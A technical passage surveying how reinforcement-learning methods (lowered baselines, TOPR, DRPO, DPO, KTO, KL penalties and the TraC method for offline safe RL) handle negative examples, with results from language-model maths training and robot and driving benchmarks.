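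A lower baseline can avoid this. With V = 0, Arnal and colleagues' formula gives the second action a probability of 83% and the third 17%, for an average reward of 0.83. If this policy then collects new data and training starts again, the third action gains probability in every round, overtakes the second in the ninth, and eventually dominates. With a baseline from 0.4 up to 0.58, the average reward still rises, to 0.8, but the third action disappears in the first round and never returns. Arnal and colleagues show that every problem has a threshold for the baseline, below which repeated rounds lead to the best action. The threshold can be well below the average reward, as it is here, and the person choosing V usually doesn't know enough about the rewards to find it.

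Above the average reward the guarantee fails. The final policy depends on where training started and may be worse than the behaviour policy.

### Bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a bandit problem, a single situation with 100 actions, whose expected rewards they drew at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy's average reward was about 0.54. As the baseline V rose towards 0.54, the trained policy got better and used fewer actions. At 0.54 it abruptly kept only one action. No baseline raised the average reward above about 0.89 in a single round, although the best action was worth 0.999. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, policies with V at or above the average never changed their first choice. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below the average, ended up at a worse policy than baselines of 0.5 or less.

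They then trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The models generated eight responses per problem, and the copy that generated them was updated only every 250 training steps, so most of the data was somewhat out of date. The baseline was the group's average reward plus an offset, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.3. Among negative offsets, higher ones generally gave higher training accuracy and, to a lesser degree, higher test accuracy. At offsets of zero and above, both training and test accuracy collapsed, and higher offsets made this happen sooner. To check that this wasn't chance, they trained Llama seven times with an offset of 0 and seven times with −0.1. All the runs at 0 collapsed, while the runs at −0.1 remained stable.

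Because the rewards here are 1 and −1, an offset of −0.1 corresponds to −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two of eight answers are correct, this offset lowers ρ from 1 to 0.75. So a rather small change in the balance made the difference between a stable run and a collapse.

The theory predicts where the collapse occurs better than it explains why. For a single problem, a baseline at the average should make the policy settle on one frequent correct answer, which would be fine. Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of variety, since one model has to answer many different problems and its responses became much more uniform as the offset rose. This is plausible, but the theorem cannot show it because it treats each problem separately. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports that training with the plain average baseline also collapsed in another set-up,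 which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, grade-school maths problems and out-of-date data.

It is less certain that a lower baseline also beats other ways of keeping training stable. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method that uses the group average but limits the size of each update. Over seven sets of maths problems, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. The lowered baseline scored higher on four sets, including a 9-point lead on a subset of MATH, but 1 to 4.5 points lower on all three sets from the American AMC and AIME competitions.

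In all these language-model experiments, the policy regularly produced new data. Huo and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the data never changes, on puzzles where the solution is an arithmetic expression with a given value. They gave a small model 6,000 puzzles, each with one correct expression and between 9 and 16 wrong ones generated by a program. They counted how often the model solved a new puzzle within eight attempts.

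| Treatment of the wrong expressions | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 14.0% |
| Same reduced negative weight for all | 14.2% |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 14.4% |

The first two figures are the best results from a search over settings with only two runs each, so differences this small mean little. On this fixed dataset, the negative weights did no visible harm once their strength was tuned, but they gave almost no improvement over imitating the correct answers.

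### A lower baseline as imitation and as pessimism

Arnal and colleagues motivate the low baseline by the idea that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own. Work from 2026 gives a different account. Write r̄ for the average reward and lower the baseline by δ. The contribution of one response to the objective is then

(r − r̄ + δ) log π = (r − r̄) log π + δ log π.

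The extra term δ log π is behaviour cloning with weight δ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* shows that with many samples this term becomes a penalty on the KL divergence between the older policy that generated the data and the current one. On this reading, lowering the baseline works by keeping the current policy close to the older one.

Adding a constant δ to every weight ties the policy to all of the data, good and bad. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, the group-average baseline gives each a weight of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. With δ = 0.1, each has weight +0.1, so the model copies eight wrong answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* also analyses an alternative that multiplies each response's weight by a factor that grows with its reward. This also adds an imitation term, but one that favours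 the better responses. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, this version earned higher rewards than GRPO while moving about as far from the initial model.

Cao and colleagues connect the lowered baseline to pessimism, the standard precaution in learning from fixed data. A policy trained on recordings can overestimate actions that the recordings hardly cover, because they contain little evidence against a favourable guess. A pessimistic method assumes the worst that the data allows. Cao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, training with a lowered baseline is equivalent to a game between the policy and an opponent. The opponent chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst, but is penalised for departing from the recorded rewards. The policy then does as well as it can under that reward function.

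Lowering the baseline reduces how much the data has to cover. With the plain average baseline, the guarantee requires data that covers what every candidate policy might do, which is hardly realistic for a language model. With the lowered baseline, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, and the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. If the recordings contain enough good driving, for example, they needn't also contain every kind of bad driving that the policy might try.

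The guarantee doesn't apply to Asymmetric REINFORCE as Arnal and colleagues ran it. The proof by Cao and colleagues requires subtracting from each reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. With neither that penalty nor a correction for the difference between the old and current policies, training that reached the best policy would generally move away from it again. The three-action example shows the same problem, since the boundary baseline takes the policy to the second-best action however much data there is. The proof also assumes that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, which is true of text generation but not of traffic.

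Their analysis also suggests that the right offset depends on the amount of data. In the proof, δ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts would make it ten times smaller. It shrinks because a policy trained on more data needs less protection from errors in its estimates. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, δ is about 0.004. That is less than a tenth of the offset that kept Llama stable, although a value chosen to make a proof work is a weak guide to practice.

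## Losses that stop pushing: tapers, sigmoids and reference policies

Lowering the baseline weakens every negative weight, but the logarithm of a probability still has no lower bound. Cutting a bad response's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective by 2.3 times the magnitude of the response's weight. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% improves the objective by the same amount, although the response has practically disappeared by then. Le Roux and colleagues point out that training can raise the objective without limit by driving one bad trajectory's probability towards zero. This can continue with a fixed dataset because the trajectory stays in the training data however unlikely it becomes under the policy.

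### What happens when training reuses a bad example

Huo and colleagues describe the process with two quantities. The remoteness of a recorded action is D = −log π(a), which grows as the policy makes the action less likely. R is the squared length of the gradient of D with respect to the policy's outputs (the average action or the logits). It measures how strongly one update moves those outputs. If training applies the same recording with weight −w again and again, with step size η, then at every step t

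D_{t+1} ≥ D_t + η w R_t and R_{t+1} ≥ R_t.

Each update with a negative weight moves the policy further from the bad action, and the next update is at least as strong as the last. This happens because a negative weight makes the policy increase D, which is a convex function of the outputs, and the slope of a convex function never decreases on the way up. A positive weight makes the policy decrease D instead. With small enough steps both D and R shrink, so imitation slows down as it succeeds.

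The effect depends on the type of policy. For a Gaussian policy with spread σ, the push is proportional to the distance between the average action and the bad one, so each update multiplies that distance by 1 + ηw/σ². If the multiplier is 1.1, a policy that starts 1° from a bad steering angle is 2.6° away after ten updates and 117° after fifty. For a softmax policy, the push on the bad action's own logit never exceeds w but doesn't fade, so the action's probability shrinks exponentially, as C's did at k = 0.5.

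The theorem covers the policy's outputs, but a real network changes those outputs through parameters that many situations share. To test whether the pattern still holds there, Huo and colleagues matched pairs of bad actions in nine D4RL datasets of simulated robots. The actions in each pair had nearly the same negative weight, but one was close to the policy and the other was far from it. In all nine datasets, the gradient of the full network grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

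### Removing the near or the far updates

A large gradient is not necessarily harmful, so Huo and colleagues tested for harm in the artificial task where the policy picks a point in a plane. At every step, they re-sorted the bad recordings into those within five standard deviations of the policy's average action and those farther away, and they changed how each group could affect training.

Removing the near updates had little effect on the collapse. Removing the far updates, or capping their size, eliminated the collapse and restored the reward. Shrinking all the negative updates by a common factor also worked, which suggests that the size of the far updates caused the collapse. Shifting the far group's share of the push to the near group only partly restored the policy.

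This is good evidence about Gaussian policies, whose push grows with distance, but weaker evidence about language models, where the push on a logit is bounded.

### One scale for every bad example

The simplest remedy multiplies every negative weight by the same number α, between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian policy, this prevents the escape only if α times the negative-to-positive ratio ρ is below 1. Choosing α therefore requires knowing ρ, and the choice has to be made again whenever the dataset changes. On the arithmetic puzzles, Huo and colleagues selected α = 1/32, which left little of the negative signal.

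Scaling down every push away from a bad action by the same factor weakens the useful pushes as well as the useless ones. A taper instead starts each push at or near full strength and reduces it as the bad action becomes less likely.

### TOPR: shrinking the push with the probability

The method of Le Roux and colleagues, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), leaves the weights of good trajectories alone and multiplies the weight of each bad one by

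min(π(τ)/μ(τ), 1),

where μ(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy. The fraction π/μ is known as the importance ratio. Once a bad response has lost half its original probability, the push on it halves, and at a hundredth of its original probability, a hundredth of the push remains. In terms of the objective, the taper replaces the logarithm with a penalty proportional to π/μ. That penalty can fall to zero but no further, so nothing is left to gain from a response that has disappeared. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper bound. They also prove that any positive floor under the factor, however small, makes the objective unbounded again if the data contains negative rewards.

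They do not taper the good examples, because a good response that the policy finds unlikely would then hardly be learned at all.

In the main TOPR experiment, Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model was then trained on these solutions in a single pass, with a reward of 1 for correct solutions and −1 for wrong ones, and no fresh data. Without a taper, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end the great majority of outputs lacked the phrase that announces the answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method on which GRPO builds, made little progress. It gives no gradient once a ratio has moved more than 20% in the intended direction, and most of the data soon passed that limit. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but clearly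 less accurate than TOPR, so the model did learn something from the wrong answers here. On the harder MATH problems, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's accuracy.

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline and found that accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH was highest when correct solutions carried only 10–20% of the total weight. This puts ρ between 4 and 9, far above the limit of 1 for an untapered policy. The taper allows this because it reduces the total negative weight as the bad responses become unlikely. In a later experiment with several rounds of data collection, they kept only one correct solution per GSM8K problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling.

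TOPR has two practical weaknesses. First, it needs μ, which is unknown for human data such as a driver's turns. Even for puzzle data generated by a program, Huo and colleagues had to fit a second model to stand in for μ. Second, the ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens. If each of 512 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the product is 0.99⁵¹² ≈ 0.006, so the push nearly stops after a very small change. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* notes that responses often exceed 10,000 tokens, where such products become extreme. Its alternative multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens, so the result doesn't automatically shrink with length.

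### The four-action example with a taper

We can work out the effect of TOPR's factor on the four-action example by hand. Here μ is each action's share of the recordings (40% for A, 30% each for B and C), and undesirable recordings have weight −k before tapering.

| Penalty k | A (safe, productive) | B (safe, slow) | C (harmful) | D (unlogged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
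| 2 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 61% |

At k = 0.5, the loss eventually eliminated C without the taper, but with the taper C settles at 6%, because the five lucky recordings keep reinforcing it at full strength while the penalty fades. This is a drawback for safety applications, since a few wrongly labelled runs are enough to keep a harmful action in the policy.

At k = 4, the taper prevents the policy from moving entirely to D, and the result no longer depends on where training starts. But the trained policy still chooses D 61% of the time, even though the data contains nothing about D. The taper stops the push on each bad action at a finite point, but it does not ensure that the probability removed by then goes to a sensible action.

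### DRPO: full strength nearby, exponential decay beyond

Huo and colleagues propose a taper that doesn't need μ. Their method, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies a negative weight by 1 as long as the remoteness D is at most a threshold τ, and beyond that by

exp(−λ(D − τ)/c),

where λ/c sets how fast the factor decays. Since D = −log π, this is the same as min(1, (e^τ π)^{λ/c}), a power of the action's current probability. TOPR turns out to be the special case in which λ/c is 1 and each example's threshold is its remoteness under the behaviour policy.

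For a Gaussian policy, the exponential taper decays faster with distance than the push grows, so very distant bad examples have almost no effect. Huo and colleagues prove that the policy then stays within a finite distance of the good examples' average for every finite ρ, without retuning. For a softmax policy, the taper slows the decline, so that after t steps the probability of a repeatedly penalised action is proportional to t^{−c/λ} instead of shrinking exponentially. If c/λ is 1, making the action ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps.

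One experiment compared DRPO with other methods on the fixed set of arithmetic puzzles, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Here D is the average per token, which avoids TOPR's problem with long responses.

| Method | Solved within eight attempts | Solved by the single most likely answer | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 14.4% | 6.8% | 99.5% |
| Variant of TOPR with a fitted μ | 14.4% | 7.5% | 99.1% |
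| DPO | 8.5% | 2.3% | 66.2% |
| DRPO | 15.7% | 7.6% | 99.4% |

The result modestly favours the taper. Asymmetric REINFORCE did best with a baseline of −1, which gives every wrong expression a weight of zero when rewards are 1 and −1. Its 14.4% is therefore a score for plain imitation, like the earlier 14.0% for ignoring the wrong expressions. DRPO's score is 1.3 points above the higher of these, and it too is the best from a search with only two runs per setting.

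The selected setting also had τ = 0. Since D is never negative, this leaves no zone of full strength. With λ/c at about 0.95, a wrong expression counts at about half its weight if its tokens have a typical probability of 50%, and at about a ninth if that probability is 10%. So the experiment supports a taper, but not exempting nearby examples from it. On the nine robot datasets, DRPO's total score was 698.8, about the same as the 698.5 achieved by CQL, an older method.

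### Conflicting results from language models

Other language-model studies also find that old negative examples can destabilise training, but differ on which updates to stop. These experiments collect new responses during training, so their data is out of date rather than fixed.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) supports Huo and colleagues' account. When many successive updates reuse responses from the same frozen policy, training keeps lowering the probability of tokens in low-scoring responses, and this over-suppression precedes the collapse. But the loss in the paper's experiment already multiplied each token's push by its importance ratio, up to a limit of 5, so the push shrank as the token became less likely. Tapering each token's push by its own ratio is evidently not always enough, because training still collapsed.

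Some developers use a hard cut-off instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open-weight model, describes dropping a response from the update if it has a negative weight and the current policy has diverged too far from the one that generated it. The developers found that this stabilized training in some settings. They kept positive responses, however old. *CARM* (2026) tested that choice on a 9-billion-parameter model, using a different measure of divergence. Dropping both positive and negative outdated responses gave 75.6% on recent AIME problems and 50.6% on a coding benchmark, compared with 60.3% and 42.2% when only negative ones were dropped. Outdated good examples can apparently do harm too, which neither TOPR nor DRPO addresses.

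Two further results go against the near-and-far finding. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) stabilises training by discarding samples that the policy already finds very likely. Training still collapsed when the filter discarded only the positive ones, so the negative updates on likely samples, the near ones, had to be discarded too. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that tighter limits on negative updates removed the divergent ones in a 3-billion-parameter model, but training still collapsed. Its explanation is that pushing down an unlikely token shifts probability back to the likely ones, and without that push the policy's choices become more random.

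These results need not contradict the experiment in the plane. Far updates were harmful there because they were enormous, and updates in a softmax policy cannot grow that large. A language model can instead fail by becoming too uniform or too random, and both near and far updates affect the balance between the two. For language models, the case for a taper therefore rests more on comparisons of whole methods, such as those for TOPR, than on the claim that distant examples cause the problem.

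### A sigmoid is a taper

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Some recent methods use it as an explicit gate on each update. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies an update by σ(χ/η), where χ is the advantage times −log π and η is a temperature. For an advantage of −1 and η = 1, the gate is σ(log π) = π/(1 + π). This is almost exactly π for a rare action, so the gate shrinks in proportion to the probability, as TOPR's factor does. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces PPO's hard cut-off with a sigmoid of the importance ratio in the objective. It uses a higher temperature for negative tokens than for positive ones, as *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, so updates on bad tokens fade faster.

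More widely used losses contain the same mechanism without the name. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ(u), where u = β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to log π(y_l) is β(1 − σ(u)). DPO pushes the rejected response down and the preferred one up with this same strength, which starts at β/2 and fades as the gap between the two responses widens.

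Because the factor depends only on the gap, it can fade while the rejected response is still common, or persist when both responses have become rare. With β = 0.1, a common choice, it falls to a fifth of its starting value only when the odds between the two responses have shifted 9¹⁰-fold, or about 3.5 billion-fold. On the arithmetic puzzles, Huo and colleagues started DPO from a model that already solved 10–14% within eight attempts, and DPO made it worse at every β they tried.

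KTO judges each response separately. Let z = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − z₀, where z₀ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. The loss is

λ_d (1 − σ(βz)) for a desirable response, and

λ_u σ(βz) for an undesirable one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the strength of the push, which is the same in both cases apart from its direction:

λ β σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)).

This is largest at z = 0 and falls towards zero in both directions. KTO therefore stops pushing down a bad response once it is very unlikely relative to the reference, as a taper should, but it also stops when the response has become very likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this useful because an example that the policy persistently fails to fit may be mislabelled, but they note that KTO may also ignore examples that are hard and important.

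Another variant trains the policy as a logistic classifier. It gives each trajectory the score ψ = β log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)], treats σ(ψ) as the predicted probability that the trajectory is desirable, and minimises −λ_d log σ(ψ) on desirable trajectories and −λ_u log(1 − σ(ψ)) on undesirable ones. The push on an undesirable trajectory's score is λ_u σ(ψ), which fades as the trajectory becomes unlikely relative to the reference policy but stays strong while it is relatively likely.

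The table shows how much of the initial push on a bad example remains after the example's probability has fallen to a given fraction of its starting value. The reference policy is the starting policy, and z₀ is zero.

| Factor | A tenth | A thousandth | A ten-billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global scale | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TOPR | 10% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 18% | 0.2% | practically 0 |
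| Logistic, β = 0.2 | 77% | 40% | 2% |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 99% | 89% | 33% |

A small β makes the taper very gentle. This matters less for a whole response, because the changes in its tokens' probabilities multiply. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20% less likely, the response falls below a billionth of its original probability.

### What the sigmoid and the reference contribute

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the effect of each part of KTO by removing it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on judged responses and scored it on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

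| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| No sigmoid | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| No reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |

Without the sigmoid, KTO reduces to plain signed weights. Since the data consisted of split pairs and both class weights were 1, ρ was exactly 1, the boundary of stability. The collapse on BIG-Bench Hard is consistent with this, although general-knowledge scores fell by only about a point.

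The log σ version is the logistic loss with z₀ added. It still tapers the push on unlikely bad responses, but unlike KTO, it keeps pushing on bad responses that stay likely and good responses that stay unlikely. The drop of about ten points suggests that easing off on such examples helped on these data, where the labels came from comparisons and many were probably wrong. It might not help where labels are reliable and a bad response that stays likely is a real danger.

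In these losses the reference policy only fixes the point from which the taper measures. It can also act directly, through a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference, which pulls the whole policy back. Huo and colleagues show that for a Gaussian policy with total positive weight p and total negative weight q, a penalty of strength γ restores a stable resting point exactly when γ exceeds q − p. That point is

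(p m₊ − q m₋ + γ m_ref) / (p − q + γ),

where m₊, m₋ and m_ref are the average actions of the good recordings, the bad recordings and the reference.

In the steering example, the good recordings are at 2° right, the bad ones are at 1° left, and the reference policy steers 1° right. With p = 1 and q = 2, the policy has no stable point without the penalty. With the penalty, it settles at 51° right when γ = 1.1, 6° when γ = 2, and 2.25° when γ = 5. A penalty barely strong enough to create a stable point is therefore of little use. A strong one also suppresses improvements, because it pulls the policy towards the reference wherever the policy has moved. A taper removes only the push from examples that have become unlikely.

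### What the class weights ask for in a logistic loss

With signed weights, λ_u sets how strongly the policy moves away from bad trajectories. Class weights in a logistic loss have a different effect, which is derived below from the loss, not from experiments.

Suppose that a trajectory makes up a share g of the desirable data and a share b of the undesirable data, and that the loss averages within each class. Its contribution to the loss is

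−λ_d g log σ(ψ) − λ_u b log(1 − σ(ψ)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ_d g (1 − σ(ψ)) = λ_u b σ(ψ), so the ideal score is

ψ* = log(λ_d/λ_u) + log(g/b).

The second term is the evidence in the data. The class weights add the same constant to every trajectory's ideal score. Since ψ is β times the log ratio, the ideal probability of the trajectory is

π(τ) = π_ref(τ) · [(λ_d/λ_u)(g/b)]^{1/β}.

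If a trajectory is equally common in both classes, the data gives no reason to change its probability. Yet with λ_d/λ_u = 4 and β = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the policy gives that trajectory 4⁵ = 1,024 times its reference probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. If a share p of judges prefers one response and the rest prefer another, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference odds between them by [p/(1 − p)]^{1/β}. With a small majority of p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 58.

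No policy can make all its trajectories 1,024 times more likely, because probabilities must sum to one. The policy must therefore miss most of its ideal scores, and the class weights determine which misses add most to the loss. With a large λ_d, leaving a desirable trajectory unlikely adds more to the loss than leaving an undesirable one likely.

The four-action example shows this with β = 1 and a reference policy cloned from all the data. With equal class weights, the ideal probabilities are 120% for A, 30% for B and 6% for C. These add up to 156%, so no policy can match them all, and the loss is lowest at 70%, 24% and 5.5%. With λ_d/λ_u = 4, the ideal probabilities add up to 624%, and the loss is lowest at 59%, 30% and 11%. Copying the desirable recordings and ignoring the rest would give almost the same policy, so weighting the good examples heavily has nearly cancelled the effect of the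 bad ones.

With the ratio reversed, at λ_d/λ_u = 1/4, the ideals are 30%, 7.5% and 1.5%. They add up to 39%, so the policy can meet all of them exactly. The remaining 61% goes to D because the loss has no term for an action that nobody recorded. A tapered penalty of 4 produced the same result.

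## A full case: classifying trajectories in offline safe reinforcement learning

Gong and colleagues apply the logistic loss to robots and driving in Contrastive Trajectory Classification (TraC, AAAI 2025), which they tested on all 38 DSRL datasets. Many earlier methods for offline safe reinforcement learning train the policy to earn reward while a second optimisation raises a penalty on cost whenever the policy exceeds its cost limit. These two optimisations work against each other, which can make training unstable. TraC avoids this by labelling whole trajectories as desirable or undesirable and training the policy so that its own probabilities separate the two groups. It needs no value estimates or separate classifier network.

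### Splitting the data

TraC uses the labelling rule described earlier. It ranks the safe runs by return and labels the top x% desirable. It labels the bottom y% undesirable, along with all unsafe runs, and training ignores the safe runs in between. The table shows the settings that Gong and colleagues chose for each simulator and how those settings would divide an invented dataset of 1,000 runs, 400 of which stay within a cost limit of 40.

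| | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable share of safe runs, x | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Undesirable share of safe runs, y | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Desirable / undesirable / ignored runs | 200 / 800 / 0 | 200 / 600 / 200 | 100 / 600 / 300 |
| Balancing factor η | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class weights λ_d / λ_u | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Temperature α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
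| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

TraC counts safe but slow runs as undesirable only in SafetyGymnasium. In the other two simulators, it pushes the policy away only from unsafe runs.

Splitting runs at the cost limit can put a run with a cost of 40 and an almost identical run with a cost of 41 in opposite classes, so the loss trains the policy toward one and away from the other. The labels are also stricter than the original problem, which limits only the average cost. A policy whose runs have a cost of 10 half the time and 60 the other half averages 35, which is acceptable, but TraC treats the runs with a cost of 60 as undesirable. Because the labels depend on the limit, changing it requires relabelling the runs and retraining the policy.

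The trajectory weights w lie between a floor δ and 1. Among safe runs in the undesirable class, w decreases as the return rises, so the slowest runs count most. The paper's text gives δ = 0.5, but its list of settings gives 0.7 for all three simulators. With a floor of 0.7, no run can count more than 1.43 times as much as another. This range is much narrower than that of Hong and colleagues' exponential weights, which made the best run count about 22,000 times as much as the worst.

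The class weights satisfy two conditions, λ_d + λ_u = 1 and

λ_d N_d / (λ_u N_u) = η,

where N_d and N_u are the numbers of desirable and undesirable runs. If the loss averages over the whole dataset, and leaving w aside, η is the total weight of the desirable class divided by that of the undesirable class. Solving the two conditions gives λ_d = ηN_u / (N_d + ηN_u). With SafetyGymnasium's settings, the example has λ_d = 0.67 and λ_u = 0.33. Each desirable run then has twice the weight of an undesirable one, but the undesirable class still has twice the total weight because it is four times as large.

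### What the score measures

The score that TraC gives a trajectory comes from a model of human preferences. In this model, people compare two runs by regret, meaning how much each run's actions lose relative to optimal behaviour. The probability that someone prefers run τ⁺ to run τ⁻ is

exp S(τ⁺) / [exp S(τ⁺) + exp S(τ⁻)], with S(τ) = Σ γ^t A*(s_t, a_t).

Here A* is the advantage of an action when the optimal policy handles everything afterwards. A standard result for policies that maximise reward while staying close to a reference policy is that A*(s,a) = α log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], where π* is the optimal policy. Gong and colleagues put the policy in training in place of π* and get the score

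ψ(τ) = α Σ γ^t log[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

This is the score of the logistic classifier in the previous section, with α in place of β and a discount on later steps. The preference formula equals σ(S(τ⁺) − S(τ⁻)), so using σ(ψ) for a single run is equivalent to comparing it with a run whose score is zero. TraC also multiplies each run's term in the logistic loss by its trajectory weight w.

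The derivation motivates the score but does not prove that it is the right one for safety. The advantage in the preference model depends only on reward, while TraC's labels also depend on a cost limit. The score also adds up contributions from single steps, but the label changes abruptly when the total cost passes the limit.

In practice the score becomes quite simple. The policy is Gaussian with a fixed spread, and Gong and colleagues compute log π(a|s) as minus the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action. Writing π(s) for that output, the score is

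ψ(τ) = α Σ γ^t ( ‖π_ref(s_t) − a_t‖² − ‖π(s_t) − a_t‖² ).

The score measures how much closer the policy is to the recorded actions than the reference policy is. The reference is trained by behavior cloning on the whole dataset, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every score starts at zero and every σ(ψ) at 0.5.

Suppose that in an unsafe drive of 100 steps with MetaDrive's settings, the clone's steering differs from the recorded steering by 0.3 at every step, on a scale from −1 to 1. If training moves the policy until it differs by 0.5, the score becomes 0.2 × 100 × (0.09 − 0.25) = −3.2. The push on the score, which is proportional to σ(ψ), has then dropped to about 8% of its initial strength. If the drive were desirable, the policy would get its highest possible score by copying it exactly, which gives 0.2 × 100 × 0.09 = 1.8. That maximum is set by the clone's own errors,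 whereas the score of an undesirable run has no minimum, so only the sigmoid stops the push.

The discount has a large effect on long runs. With γ = 0.99, step 100 counts 37% as much as the first step, and step 500 counts less than 1% as much. Gong and colleagues use the discount to reduce variance.

### Results against two kinds of cloning

The table gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost. A cost of at most 1 means the policy stayed within the limit. Each figure is an average over three cost limits and three random seeds.

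| Simulator | Cloning everything | Cloning only safe runs | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

In BulletSafetyGym, TraC earned nearly as much reward as a policy cloned from all the trajectories, with less than a sixth of the cost. In MetaDrive, it earned about three times the reward of a policy cloned from only the safe trajectories, with a similar cost. In SafetyGymnasium, it had more reward than the policy cloned from safe trajectories, but also more cost.

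Averaged over limits and seeds, TraC's cost stayed within the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks, and the safe clone's did on 31. TraC's four failures were all in SafetyGymnasium. The safe clone also failed on four tasks there, including three of the same ones. The next table compares the costs on the tasks where TraC failed.

| Task | Cloning everything | Cloning only safe runs | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
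| CarCircle1 | 4.39 | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| CarCircle2 | 6.44 | 3.38 | 2.33 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 4.72 | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 13.10 | 0.54 | 2.50 |

In three of the four, deleting the unsafe runs gave a safer policy than training against them. The clearest case is HalfCheetahVelocity, in which a robot body earns reward for running and incurs cost above a speed limit. TraC's reward there was 0.96, close to the 0.97 for a clone of all the data, while a clone of only the safe runs got 0.88. One possible reason TraC was less safe is the way it selects its examples. In a speed task, the safe runs with the highest returns are likely to be just under the limit, so a policy that copies them slightly wrong goes too fast. TraC also starts from a clone of all the data, whose cost in this task is 13 times the cost limit.

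The MetaDrive figures come from the version of the paper dated April 19, 2025. An earlier version gave TraC an average reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 on MetaDrive. The figures for the competing methods were the same in both versions. On mediummean, the task with medium roads and average traffic, TraC's reward rose from 0.32 to 0.74 between versions and its cost from 0.06 to 0.58. Both policies are safe, but the earlier one is far more cautious. Some change to the set-up evidently affected the result more than any of the weights that Gong and colleagues varied.

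Gong and colleagues also compared TraC with five methods designed for offline reinforcement learning. The closest competitor, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), earned rewards of 0.54 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.68 in BulletSafetyGym, both higher than TraC's. But its average costs there were slightly over the limit, at 1.06 and 1.04, and it stayed within the limit on only 21 of the 38 tasks.

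### How much the undesirable runs contribute

TraC's lead over the safe clone doesn't by itself show that the undesirable runs helped, because the two methods differ in other ways too. TraC pushes away from the undesirable class, but it also copies only the safe runs with the best returns, gives better runs more weight, and starts from a clone of all the runs. In MetaDrive, the desirable class is the top quarter of the safe runs, and a clone of those alone would probably get higher returns than a clone of all the safe runs.

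A fairer comparison keeps the method and removes one class, as Gong and colleagues did on three tasks. Policies trained only on undesirable runs typically had very low reward, and in AntCircle, where a four-legged robot moves around a circle, they also had very high cost. That fits the loss, which a policy can reduce by moving away from the recorded actions in any direction, including a dangerous one. Policies trained only on desirable runs had high reward and fairly low cost. Training on both classes gave the best results.

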